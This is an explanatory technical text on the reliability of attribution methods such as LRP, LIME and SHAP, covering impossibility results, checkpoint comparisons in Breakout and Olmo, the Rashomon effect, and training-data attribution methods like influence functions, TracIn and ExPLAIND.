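Attributions can also disagree because they come from different models. Madsen and colleagues cite work showing that two models with the same accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input. Each attribution may be faithful to its own model, so a finding about one trained network may not hold after retraining with another random seed.

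### What some attributions cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods cannot answer certain questions people use them for, such as whether raising one feature of a loan application would raise the score a bank's model gives it. The theorems cover methods that are both "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

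A model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. Compare

$$f_A(x)=2x,\qquad f_B(x)=4x-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.75)$$

at $x=1$, with a baseline of 0. Both models output 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 2 in both. But raising $x$ to 1.1 lifts the output of $f_A$ to 2.2 and lowers the output of $f_B$ to 1.6. The positive score doesn't tell the applicant which way to go.

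The general proof works in the same way. Fix the model's behaviour near the input however you like, and then bend the function further away until the attribution takes any value you choose. A neural network of moderate size can represent the result. Now let someone decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model has. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity the same for the second. For complete and linear methods,

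$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin, without looking at the attribution, already achieves a total of 1.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict how raising a feature would change the output, and whether they could predict if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Their version of LIME perturbed inputs with small random noise and treated single pixels as features on images, so the results are weak evidence about the usual version, which uses superpixels.

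The theorems don't cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to any particular value, and Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss LRP. LRP's conservation resembles completeness, but for the basic rule the match is exact only in networks without biases. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases always doubles the output, so these networks are too restricted to meet the theorem's assumptions. On the two models above, the basic rule with biases in the denominators gives 2 for $f_A$ and −4 for $f_B$. Both scores have the right sign for the effect of a small increase in $x$, but the score for $f_B$ is wrong about the effect of removing $x$, since setting $x$ to 0 lowers both outputs by 2.

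For questions about a specific change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and querying the model, many times if necessary. The number of queries needed depends on how many features may change together. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five random queries. For ten features at once, a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 queries. Running that many is often practical for a small image classifier, but much less so for a large language model.

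### A test plan

These steps assume that nobody built the model to mislead explanation methods, which is possible.

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction about an edit, such as "erasing the tag lowers the logit for 'horse' by at least 1". Write down the LRP rules or the LIME settings, and the baseline.
2. Do a dry run, as Zhou and colleagues advise. Train a network of the same design on scrambled labels with an artefact like the one you suspect, and check that the method finds it. Include images where the artefact's absence is the clue.
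3. Explain a second class for the same input, and then the original class after randomising the top layer. Keep the signs of the scores. If the maps stay nearly identical while the logits change a great deal, use another rule. Don't choose between the remaining rules by how much their maps change.
4. Delete features from the highest score down, then start from an empty input and add them back in the same order. Use at least two replacements, for example grey and blur, and compare the results with a random order and, for images, an edge detector.
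5. Make the edit from step 1 on a few hundred inputs that played no part in forming the hypothesis, along with a control edit of the same size somewhere else in each image. Report how often the prediction held. If this result contradicts the heatmap, believe the edits, provided that the edited images still look like ones the model could meet in use.

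## Comparing explanations across training checkpoints

Someone who has checked an explanation method on a finished network can also run it on earlier checkpoints to find out when the network began to rely on a cue. If anything else changes between checkpoints, such as LIME's random seed or the size of the network's outputs, the explanations will differ for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

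### A protocol

1. Save the weights at regular intervals. The spacing limits how precisely the series can date a change.
2. Choose the inputs before looking at any maps, and use the same ones for every checkpoint.
3. Explain the same logit, or the same difference between two logits, each time. If the program explains whichever answer ranks highest, the map may change only because the answer did.
4. Keep the method's settings constant. For LRP, these are the rules and their parameters. For LIME, they are the patches, the baseline, the kernel width and the random seed, so that every checkpoint receives the same altered copies. Then repeat the whole series with a few other seeds.
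5. Normalise the scores so that checkpoints with larger outputs don't dominate, but keep the raw scores as well.
6. Train the network several times from different random starting weights, and plot each run separately.
7. At every checkpoint, record how well the network performs and how its output changes when someone edits the suspected cue.

Using the same epsilon at every checkpoint can distort comparisons made with the epsilon rule. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a neuron whose weighted inputs sum to 0.1 passes on half of its relevance, while one whose weighted inputs sum to 10 passes on 99%. If these sums grow during training, more relevance reaches the input even when the relative contributions stay the same. Setting epsilon to a fixed fraction of the typical sum in each layer avoids this.

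Normalising can also make a feature's contribution seem to shrink when it hasn't changed. Suppose a source tag and a horse each receive a relevance of 1 at one checkpoint, and the horse's relevance later rises to 3 while the tag's stays at 1. The tag's share falls from 50% to 25%, although the raw scores show that it adds as much to the logit as before.

### Ball, paddle and tunnel in Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues, who also studied the pinball agent that didn't use its flippers, followed most of these steps with another Atari game, Breakout. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and scores many points with little help from the paddle.

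The network receives the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and predicts the long-term reward of each possible action. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates and saved a snapshot after each epoch. They did this six times, which gave them 1,200 snapshots.

The fixed inputs came from a fully trained network that played for 2,000 frames, with 500 frames taken from the early part of the game and 500 from the late part. If every snapshot had supplied its own frames, the early snapshots would have dug no tunnels, and there would have been nothing to measure. But a beginner network had rarely or never met the late-game frames during its own play, so its maps for them may reveal little about how it handled the situations it did meet.

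They then measured the relevance in three regions. The ball's region was a rectangle around it with a margin of two pixels, which counted only while the ball was below the bricks. The paddle had a similar rectangle, which counted only when it didn't overlap with the ball's. The tunnel region consisted of the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall. For each region they computed the relative relevance,

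$$r=\frac{R_{\text{obj}}/A_{\text{obj}}}{R_{\text{all}}/A_{\text{all}}},$$

where $R_{\text{obj}}$ is the relevance in the object's region, $A_{\text{obj}}$ is the number of pixels there, and $R_{\text{all}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ are the same quantities for the whole frame. A value of 1 means that the object's pixels are as relevant as the average pixel. If a ball region of 36 pixels holds 5% of the relevance in a frame of 7,056 pixels, $r$ is $0.05\times7056/36=9.8$. Dividing by the total relevance matters because better-trained networks predict higher rewards, so LRP has more relevance to distribute.

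Relative relevance rose first for the ball and a few epochs later for the paddle. For the tunnel, it started to rise after about 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. This order makes sense because the ball's movement directly predicts a change in score, while the paddle affects the score only later, when it saves the ball, and a tunnel affects it later still.

The networks' play changed at about the same time, with attempts to build tunnels from roughly epoch 40 onward. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tracked how much the network's predicted reward depended on its choice of action, dividing the gap between the highest and lowest predicted rewards by the highest. After 2 epochs this number fluctuated without a pattern. After 20 epochs it had peaks, and after 200 it stayed close to zero except when a falling ball reached a height at which the paddle had to act. This measurement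 doesn't use an attribution method, so it is a useful independent check on the heatmaps.

Two choices limit what the maps can show. The researchers explained the action that each snapshot ranked highest, so two snapshots' maps of the same frame may explain different actions. Above the first layer, they also used the positive-contributions rule, which tends to produce similar maps for every output. This similarity makes the first problem less serious, but it also makes the maps a poor guide to why a network preferred moving left to moving right.

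### What moved the dates

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs. In a network with one fewer convolutional layer, the ball and paddle became relevant about five epochs later than in the original design. The tunnel's relevance rose in two steps and ended higher than in the original. The other network kept all three convolutional layers but had one fully connected layer instead of two. Its ball and paddle became relevant very early, but the tunnel never did, and the network returned only about three balls out of four.

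They also varied the replay memory, a store of past game situations from which training draws its examples. When the memory is full, each new situation replaces the oldest one.

| Situations in memory | Rise in tunnel relevance |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | Earlier and more gradual, reaching a lower level |
| 1,000,000 | Between the other two |
| 5,000,000 | Later and more abrupt, reaching a higher level |

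A series of checkpoints from one training set-up shows when relevance on the tunnel rose but not why. The network may have needed until then to learn how to use what its lower layers detected. Random moves may also have delayed the rise. Training started with only random moves and gradually reduced them to 10%, and an agent that moves at random rarely keeps a game going long enough to open a tunnel. Each of these explanations fits a curve that starts to rise around epoch 50.

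The memory experiment provides some evidence about the cause, because changing one part of the training, the memory size, changed when the strategy appeared. The researchers suggest that a large memory delays the strategy because it stays full of short, clumsy early games for longer, while a small one holds too few examples of advanced play. This is plausible, but memory size affects both how long the early games remain and how many advanced examples fit. Deleting only the early games from the large memory would test whether they cause the delay.

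### Relevance on the tunnel and aiming at the tunnel

Plain gradient maps, another attribution method, would have missed the change in strategy. When Lapuschkin and colleagues computed them for the same snapshots, the maps showed no weight on the tunnel at any point in training. Gradients were also stronger around the ball than on it, because they show where a change would most affect the predicted reward.

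In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues had earlier compared checkpoints with a perturbation method, blurring one small region of the frame at a time and measuring how much the agent's two outputs changed. One output chose actions and the other estimated future reward. They viewed checkpoints ten million game frames apart, again on frames from fully trained agents. In Breakout, the resulting maps were unfocused at first. Later, the action output responded to the ball and paddle, and the reward estimate responded to the upper left corner, where the agent dug its tunnel. These results agree with the LRP series, but they come from looking at selected frames instead of measuring regions across many frames.

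In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested whether agents learn to aim at tunnels, using a Breakout agent they had trained themselves. In a version of the game that let them rearrange the bricks, they shifted the whole wall sideways with its tunnel intact. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the high scores in the explanation should have moved with the tunnel, but they weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Mirroring the wall, alone or together with the ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either. The agent seems to have responded to a location on the screen at least as much as to the tunnel.

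Atrey and colleagues used gradient, blurring and object-masking maps, so their result does not refute the LRP series. But the LRP maps have limited resolution. Tunnel pixels are black, with a value of zero, and receive relevance only because Lapuschkin and colleagues used the $w^2$ rule at the input, which ignores pixel values. That rule spreads each first-layer neuron's relevance over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which is wider than a column of bricks at this scale. Some of the "tunnel" relevance may therefore belong to the bricks next to it. The series supports the claim that the edges of the wall became more relevant after epoch 50. Supporting the claim about tunnels would require moving the tunnel to the middle of the wall in the fixed frames and rerunning snapshots from, say, epochs 30 and 100.

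Similar maps do not guarantee similar behaviour either. In another game, Amidar, the agent's maps often highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues changed that number in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random values. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died early. Yet the score display's relevance over time followed nearly the same pattern as before. Comparing maps from two checkpoints could likewise miss a difference in behaviour.

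### Fine-tuning checkpoints of Olmo

Tan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, from the stages after its initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

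They used IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, to collect failures from the checkpoint at step 1,000 of fine-tuning. For each failure, they identified the wrong token and a better alternative, as in their study of Qwen3. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits at twelve later checkpoints: eight from fine-tuning, one from after preference optimisation and three from reinforcement learning. In the resulting relevance maps, negative scores favour the better token. To compare the maps, they divided each token's score by the largest score in its map, leaving out special tokens, and grouped the scores into the instruction, the rest of the request, and the answer so far.

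The largest shift came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when relevance on the request and the answer so far fell sharply. A second drop, again mainly in those two groups, came between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Relevance on the instruction fell more steadily. Preference optimisation pushed all three groups further towards the better token, and reinforcement learning changed them only modestly. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning mainly trained multi-step reasoning, which IFEval doesn't test, and because fine-tuning had already corrected many of the failures.

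Relevance dropped at the same steps as the logit difference, but that is partly automatic, as in the Qwen3 comparison. The uneven changes across the three groups are more informative because the logit difference alone doesn't determine them. Tan and colleagues interpret the early shift as the model focusing more on the task and relying less on simply continuing its earlier text. One test would be to change the earlier text and check whether the step-1,000 checkpoint reacts more strongly than the step-2,000 one.

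### Starting from failures

Every case in the Olmo series was a failure at step 1,000, so regression to the mean makes later improvement likely even if the model learned nothing. Suppose that in 100 cases the model has no lasting preference between the wrong token and the better one, but chance differences between checkpoints put the logit difference at either +2, favouring the wrong token, or −2, favouring the better one. At step 1,000, about 50 cases favour the wrong token, and their average is +2. At the next checkpoint, about half of those 50 have switched to −2, so their average drops to 0. Over the same period, the average for the 50 cases left out of the study rises from −2 to 0, which is a change for the worse.

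In this example the whole drop happens in the first interval, which is also where the Olmo series has its largest shift. The later shifts are better evidence of learning, because the selection used only step 1,000. They still aren't conclusive, since a chance preference may last for several checkpoints and fade slowly. The selection rules described earlier add to the problem, because requiring a clear lead for the wrong token makes regression to the mean stronger, and mistakes that are one token away from success may be easier for training to fix.

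Fine-tuning is supposed to improve instruction-following, so part of the early shift is probably real, but curves that follow only the failures can't show how much. One remedy is to also follow the cases in which the better token led at step 1,000. If these drift towards the wrong token by a similar amount, chance explains most of the shift. They would also reveal anything the model unlearned, which the early failures cannot. Another remedy is to select the failures with one training run and draw the curves from a second run, whose chance preferences did not affect the selection.

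### Scores that lag behind the network

Nobody knows independently how much each Breakout or Olmo checkpoint relied on a given input. Zhou and colleagues knew this roughly for their networks because they had planted the only useful cue in their bird photographs. If a network uses the cue correctly on a fraction $u$ of the photographs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $0.5+0.5u$, so 80% accuracy corresponds to $u=0.6$. Real networks may not divide the photographs so neatly, but their accuracy can rise well above 50% only if they rely more on the cue.

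The researchers computed attributions at intermediate epochs and plotted the share that fell on the cue's region against test accuracy. The share should have risen with accuracy, and it did so most consistently for SHAP with a watermark. For the other combinations of method and cue, including those with LIME, the trend was very mild or noisy. They did not test LRP.

A flat curve is therefore poor evidence that a network's reliance on a cue stayed the same. Before drawing conclusions from one, it makes sense for researchers to extend the dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend from a single network to a series of checkpoints. They would train a network with a planted cue, save checkpoints along the way, and check whether the scores on the cue rise with accuracy. If the scores don't rise, the method cannot show when a real network adopted a similar cue.

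Another option is to measure a named feature's influence directly. *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level Using Conditional Independence* tracks how a network's use of human-defined features changes during training, with melanoma classification as one of its tasks. Such tests compare inputs that share a correct label. If tagged horse photographs consistently get higher "horse" scores than untagged ones, the score is related to the tag even among horses. This avoids heatmaps, but someone has to think of the tag first, and another feature that accompanies the tag could produce the same result.

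### Scores that change whatever the network learns

Other properties of a map change in every training run, which makes them look more meaningful than they are. In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions During Training of Neural Networks*, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) trained networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. During training, they computed LRP and GradCAM maps for both training images and new ones.

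They reduced each map to two numbers, its Frobenius norm and its entropy. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores, measures the map's overall size. The entropy, $H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, is high when scores are spread out and low when they are concentrated. For example, the entropy is 2 bits if four pixels each hold a quarter of the relevance, but about 1.36 bits if one pixel holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each.

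As training went on, the maps grew in size and their entropy fell, both in a network that generalised well to new images and in one that slightly overfitted (did better on its training images than on new ones). The correlations, however, did differ with overfitting. The GradCAM values were too volatile to give a clear result.

LRP relevance scores grow during training partly because they divide up a logit, and logits usually grow as a network becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. The fall in entropy is less automatic, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change each score's share of the total. But a classifier that relies more and more on snow would also produce more concentrated heatmaps. Large, sharp heatmaps at late checkpoints therefore don't show that the network has learned the right features, and a comparison across checkpoints should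 instead track the share of relevance on particular features.

### LIME at two points in training

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with LIME in *Unveiling the Black Box*. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks, and explained the same action after episodes 10 and 25. At episode 10, LIME gave small weights to many features. By episode 25, the feature recording whether that action had succeeded had a dominant positive weight, and features recording failures had negative weights. SHAP explanations changed in much the same way.

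The agent's raw scores for its possible actions ranged from about −0.75 to 0.5 at the start of the same period and from about −7 to 7.5 at the end, a range more than eleven times as wide. If a surrogate imitates such scores, its coefficients can grow by a similar factor while the features keep the same relative importance. The change from many small weights to one dominant weight is better evidence that the agent's reasons changed. This evidence would be stronger if the dominant weight appeared with several LIME seeds and in several training runs.

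Goel and colleagues conclude that LIME explains individual decisions but not how the agent's preferences develop, and they rate its diagnostic value as low. They compare it with their own framework, which records internal signals throughout training, such as the agent's prediction errors. LIME is at a disadvantage partly because they applied it at only two points in training. Two snapshots from any method cannot show whether a change was gradual or happened suddenly at episode 24, and a developer could run LIME after every episode.

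Using more checkpoints would show more precisely when the change happened, but not why, and would require more computation. With 5,000 queries per explanation, 100 fixed inputs and 50 checkpoints, LIME needs 25 million queries, while LRP needs 5,000 forward and backward passes. If the weights are available, it takes less computation to run LRP on every checkpoint and LIME only on the few near a change in the LRP curve.

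## Explaining why training produced a behaviour

An explanation of the finished network alone cannot show when a change happened during training or what caused it. A model with only two weights is enough to prove this, because different training runs can give it exactly the same final weights. Checkpoints can show when a change happened without showing its cause.

### Two runs, one finished model

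The model is $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $(f-y)^2$. The gradient for one training example is $2(f-y)x$, so each step moves the weights parallel to that example's input $x$.

Run A starts at $(0,0)$ and trains on a single example, $x=(1,1)$ with $y=1$. Both weights rise by equal amounts until they add up to 1, so the run ends at $(0.5,0.5)$. Run B starts at $(0.5,0)$ and trains on $x=(0,1)$ with $y=0.5$. Only $w_2$ changes, because the first input is zero, and it rises to 0.5, so Run B also ends at $(0.5,0.5)$.

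LRP's basic rule gives models A and B the same scores, $(0.5x_1,\,0.5x_2)$, on every input. LIME, with the same settings and random seed, runs both models on the same altered copies of the input, gets the same outputs and fits the same surrogate. Any procedure that uses only the finished model and an input must return the same result for both.

Yet the training example had different effects in the two runs. Without it, run A would have stayed at $(0,0)$ and run B at $(0.5,0)$. Both finished models output 0.5 for the input $(1,0)$, but A's output is entirely due to the training example, while B gave the same output before training began. Even a perfectly faithful LRP or LIME explanation of the finished model cannot reveal this difference.

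Many training runs start as run B did, because developers often begin with weights that someone else has trained, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for the husky classifier.

Saved checkpoints would distinguish these two runs, since for the input $(1,1)$ LRP gives $(0,0)$ at the start of A and $(0.5,0)$ at the start of B. But a third run can match A at every checkpoint with different data. Run C starts at $(0,0)$ and trains on two examples at once, $(1,0)$ with $y=0.5$ and $(0,1)$ with $y=0.5$. If it adds up their errors and uses twice A's step size, its weights equal A's after every step. Training C without its first example would leave the weights at $(0,0.5)$, but one can't work this out from the checkpoints without also having the data.

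### One training set, several explanations

The same data can also produce models with different explanations. If the model starts at $(0.8,0)$ and is trained on A's example, both weights rise by 0.1 and training ends at $(0.9,0.1)$. This model fits the example exactly, as A does, but LRP's scores for $(1,1)$ are $(0.9,0.1)$ instead of $(0.5,0.5)$.

The two models agree whenever $x_1=x_2$. If a source tag and a horse always appeared together, we could not tell from test photographs of the same kind which of the two a classifier mainly relied on.

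Many different models can perform equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much explanations vary among such models. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varying only the random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. On the breast-cancer data, all 100 qualified, and their output probabilities were almost identical.

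Müller and colleagues used LIME, SHAP and three gradient methods to compare pairs of networks on inputs to which both gave the same label. The lists of top features differed widely in nearly all cases. Random sampling in LIME is unlikely to be the main reason, because the team had first raised the number of samples until repeated explanations of the same network became stable. LIME and SHAP were somewhat more consistent between networks than the gradient methods.

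In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) included LRP and trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. For networks that predicted the same class, they measured the share of top features that two attributions had in common. Changing the starting weights generally gave the least overlap on tabular data, while the three sources of randomness had more similar effects on images. They caution that different attributions do not prove that the networks use different mechanisms, since the attribution method may itself be unreliable.

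The same variation affects other kinds of explanation. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that a change to the input that reverses one model's decision often doesn't reverse the decision of an equally good model. A bank that retrains its model can therefore give an applicant the same decision for a different reason, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

Explaining why training produced one of these models rather than another requires more than one run. Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine that variation between runs is also useful. If an internal structure and a behaviour appear together across many runs that differ only in their random starts, they are probably linked.

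### Saphra's case and the reply to it

Saphra's main argument is that people who study finished models can easily form plausible but false explanations of what the parts are for. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though their responses make them seem necessary. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that found these neurons were left over from early training.

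This example matters for LRP, which can assign relevance to hidden neurons. A high score shows that a neuron takes part in the trained network's calculation, but not that a network needs such a neuron to do the task. Switching the neuron off after training doesn't show this either, because the rest of the network has adapted to its presence.

In The Gradient, Saphra gives another example from her own work. Her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers many times and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs had become trapped in separate regions, but the same clusters would have appeared if some runs were merely slower and would later have joined the better group. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to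 the better cluster.

A model's training history can also strengthen a claim about how it works. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a study of how language models distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". In a small model, certain attention heads began to attend to the informative word at about the time the model began to separate the two meanings. Disabling those heads reduced this ability at later checkpoints but had no effect at early ones, before the ability had developed. Disabling them never removed the ability completely, and in larger models other heads could partly take over.

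Biderman and colleagues want explanations of training that let developers predict a behaviour before a run finishes, redirect the run if necessary, and eventually design training to produce the behaviour they want. They contrast this with repairs made after training. When the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the underlying bias in place.

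In fairness to LRP and LIME, they were designed to answer a different question, and a user can do a lot without knowing a model's training history. A and B will give the same output on every future input, and they will change in the same way if both are trained further on the same new example by plain gradient descent. A user deciding whether to rely on the finished model therefore doesn't, in principle, need to know which run produced it. In practice, nobody can test a large network on every input, and its history can suggest which inputs to try.

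The reply doesn't help someone who is about to train the next model, because the right fix depends on why the model came to rely on the tag. If the tag was in the photographs, a developer should remove it from them, but this may achieve little if the reliance came with the pretrained weights. Several methods now try to estimate the cause.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would happen to the loss on a test example $z'$ if training gave slightly more weight to a training example $z$. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The formula is

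$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z')=-\nabla\ell(\hat w,z')\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w,z),$$

where $\hat w$ are the final weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, records how the slope of the training loss for each weight changes when any other weight changes. A negative result means that extra weight on $z$ would lower the loss on $z'$.

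An influence estimate can be accurate for one example and far too small for a group. Suppose the one-weight model $f=wx$ is trained on ten identical examples with $x=1$ and $y=1$. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples, plus a penalty of $\tfrac12w^2$. The trained weight is $10/11$, or about 0.909. Removing one example and retraining lowers it by 0.0091, close to the influence estimate of 0.0083. Removing all ten lowers it by 0.909, but ten times the estimate is only 0.083. Spurious cues usually appear in many similar examples, so removing one tagged horse photograph may change almost nothing even if the tagged photographs together determine the behaviour.

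In run A the method fails completely. $H$ has no inverse, because one example can't determine two weights. The usual remedy is to add a small number to the diagonal of $H$, but the result is then zero, because the gradient is zero when the model fits the example perfectly. Giving the example extra weight therefore changes nothing, even though removing it would have left the model at $(0,0)$.

The formula also assumes that training has fully converged, which is rarely true of large networks. It is also hard to compute, because it requires inverting the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) could compute the exact inverse only for the last layer of their image classifier, and treated the layers below as fixed.

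### TracIn

Garima and colleagues proposed a method called TracIn that follows the actual run instead of imagining a different one. Each time training uses example $z$, TracIn records how far the loss on $z'$ falls:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\big].$$

If every training step uses one example, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on $z'$. An example's score is positive if training on it lowered this loss overall and negative if it raised it.

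For run A, $z'$ is the input $(1,0)$ with a target of 0.5, and the step size is 0.125. The weights go from $(0,0)$ to $(0.25,0.25)$ to $(0.375,0.375)$ and so on, while the loss on $z'$ falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 to 0.0156 and eventually to zero. TracIn assigns the full 0.25 reduction in loss to run A's only training example. In run B, the loss on $z'$ is zero from the start, and TracIn assigns zero to the training example. TracIn therefore distinguishes two runs that LRP and LIME cannot.

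The ideal version requires knowing $z'$ during training. The practical versions estimate each fall in the loss from the gradients, as $\eta_t\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. At A's first step the two gradients are $(-1,0)$ and $(-2,-2)$. Their dot product is 2, which gives an estimate of 0.25, but the loss fell by 0.1875. Over the whole run the estimates add up to 0.33 instead of 0.25. With steps a tenth as large, they add up to 0.256. In a test on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes.

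Storing the weights after every step is impractical, so the usual version, TracInCP, adds up the estimates at the saved checkpoints only:

$$\sum_{c}\eta_c\;g_c(z)\cdot g_c(z').$$

Here $g_c(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, computed with the weights saved at checkpoint $c$, and $\eta_c$ is the step size at that checkpoint.

This needs no matrix inversion, but the score depends on which checkpoints are used. The last checkpoint of run A would give a score of zero because both gradients have vanished. In the digit test, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

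Their main experiment tested how well TracIn finds wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the incorrect class with the highest model score, then ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and another method. Correcting the labels found with TracIn and retraining also improved test accuracy more than doing the same with the other two methods.

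That result is useful, but it is a narrower test than explaining other predictions. When $z$ and $z'$ are the same, the product in the formula is the squared length of the example's own gradient, so the ranking favours examples with large gradients, which mislabelled images tend to have. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that the same property leads TracIn to overestimate the influence of outliers. Garima and colleagues filtered out misclassified training examples when they explained predictions on text and photographs, because these examples appeared on the lists for many different inputs.

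Real training steps also use batches of examples. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the ideal version's assumption of one example per step unrealistic. TracIn divides a batch's estimated effect among its examples according to each one's gradient. This way of dividing it is a convention, much like LRP's rules for dividing relevance.

Suppose run A alternated between two copies of its example. The ideal TracIn scores for $z'$ would be 0.20 for the copy used first and 0.05 for the other. Removing either copy would leave the final weights unchanged, because the remaining one would take them to $(0.5,0.5)$ by itself. Biderman and colleagues distinguish the two questions here. The first is how much each example contributed to the model in the actual run, and the second is what would happen if someone changed or reshuffled the data and trained again. They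 complain that papers often confuse the two.

### Dividing up the whole run

Loss change allocation, which Lan and others introduced in 2019, divides the change in the loss among the network's weights rather than among its training examples. In run A, the two weights move together, and the method assigns half of the fall in training loss to each. In run B, it assigns the whole fall to $w_2$ because $w_1$ never moves. According to *ExPLAIND*, this division is approximate and does not connect the data to the predictions.

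*ExPLAIND* instead divides the model's output among the training examples, the weights and the training steps at once. Its central theorem is an exact identity:

$$f_{\text{final}}(x)=f_{\text{start}}(x)-\sum_{k}\sum_{s}\phi_s^{\text{test}}(x)\cdot\phi_s^{\text{train}}(x_k)-\sum_s\phi_s^{\text{test}}(x)\cdot r_s.$$

Here $\phi_s^{\text{test}}(x)$ is the rate at which the output for $x$ changes with each weight, averaged along the straight line between the weights before and after step $s$. The term $\phi_s^{\text{train}}(x_k)$ is training example $k$'s contribution to that step. The last term accounts for weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. The theorem holds for AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, so an example used in one step also affects later steps.

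Both trained models output 1 for the input $(1,1)$. In run A, the starting weights contribute 0 and the training example contributes 1, half of it through each weight. In run B, the starting weights and the example each contribute 0.5, and the example's contribution comes entirely through $w_2$. For the input $(1,0)$, both models output 0.5, and the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Run A | Run B |
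|---|---|---|
| LRP or LIME on the finished model | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| LRP at the first checkpoint | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Influence function, with the adjusted Hessian | 0 | 0 |
| TracIn, ideal version | 0.25 | 0 |
| *ExPLAIND* | 0 from the start, 0.5 from the example | 0.5 from the start, 0 from the example |
| Output after retraining without the example | 0 | 0.5 |

On real networks, a program has to approximate the average along each step by sampling points on the line. With 100 points, the sum reproduced every classification decision of three small networks. With 10 points, it reproduced only 75% of decisions for one of the three, a transformer.

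That transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It showed grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. It had memorised the examples by about step 800 and reached 100% accuracy on new ones at step 1,939. The influence scores suggested that the middle layers formed a useful representation first and the input and output layers then adjusted to it.

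The researchers tested this by training new networks. They copied the attention layer and the first of the two layers after it from the finished network, and set all other weights randomly. The new networks generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. This intervention is much stronger evidence for the account than the scores that suggested it.

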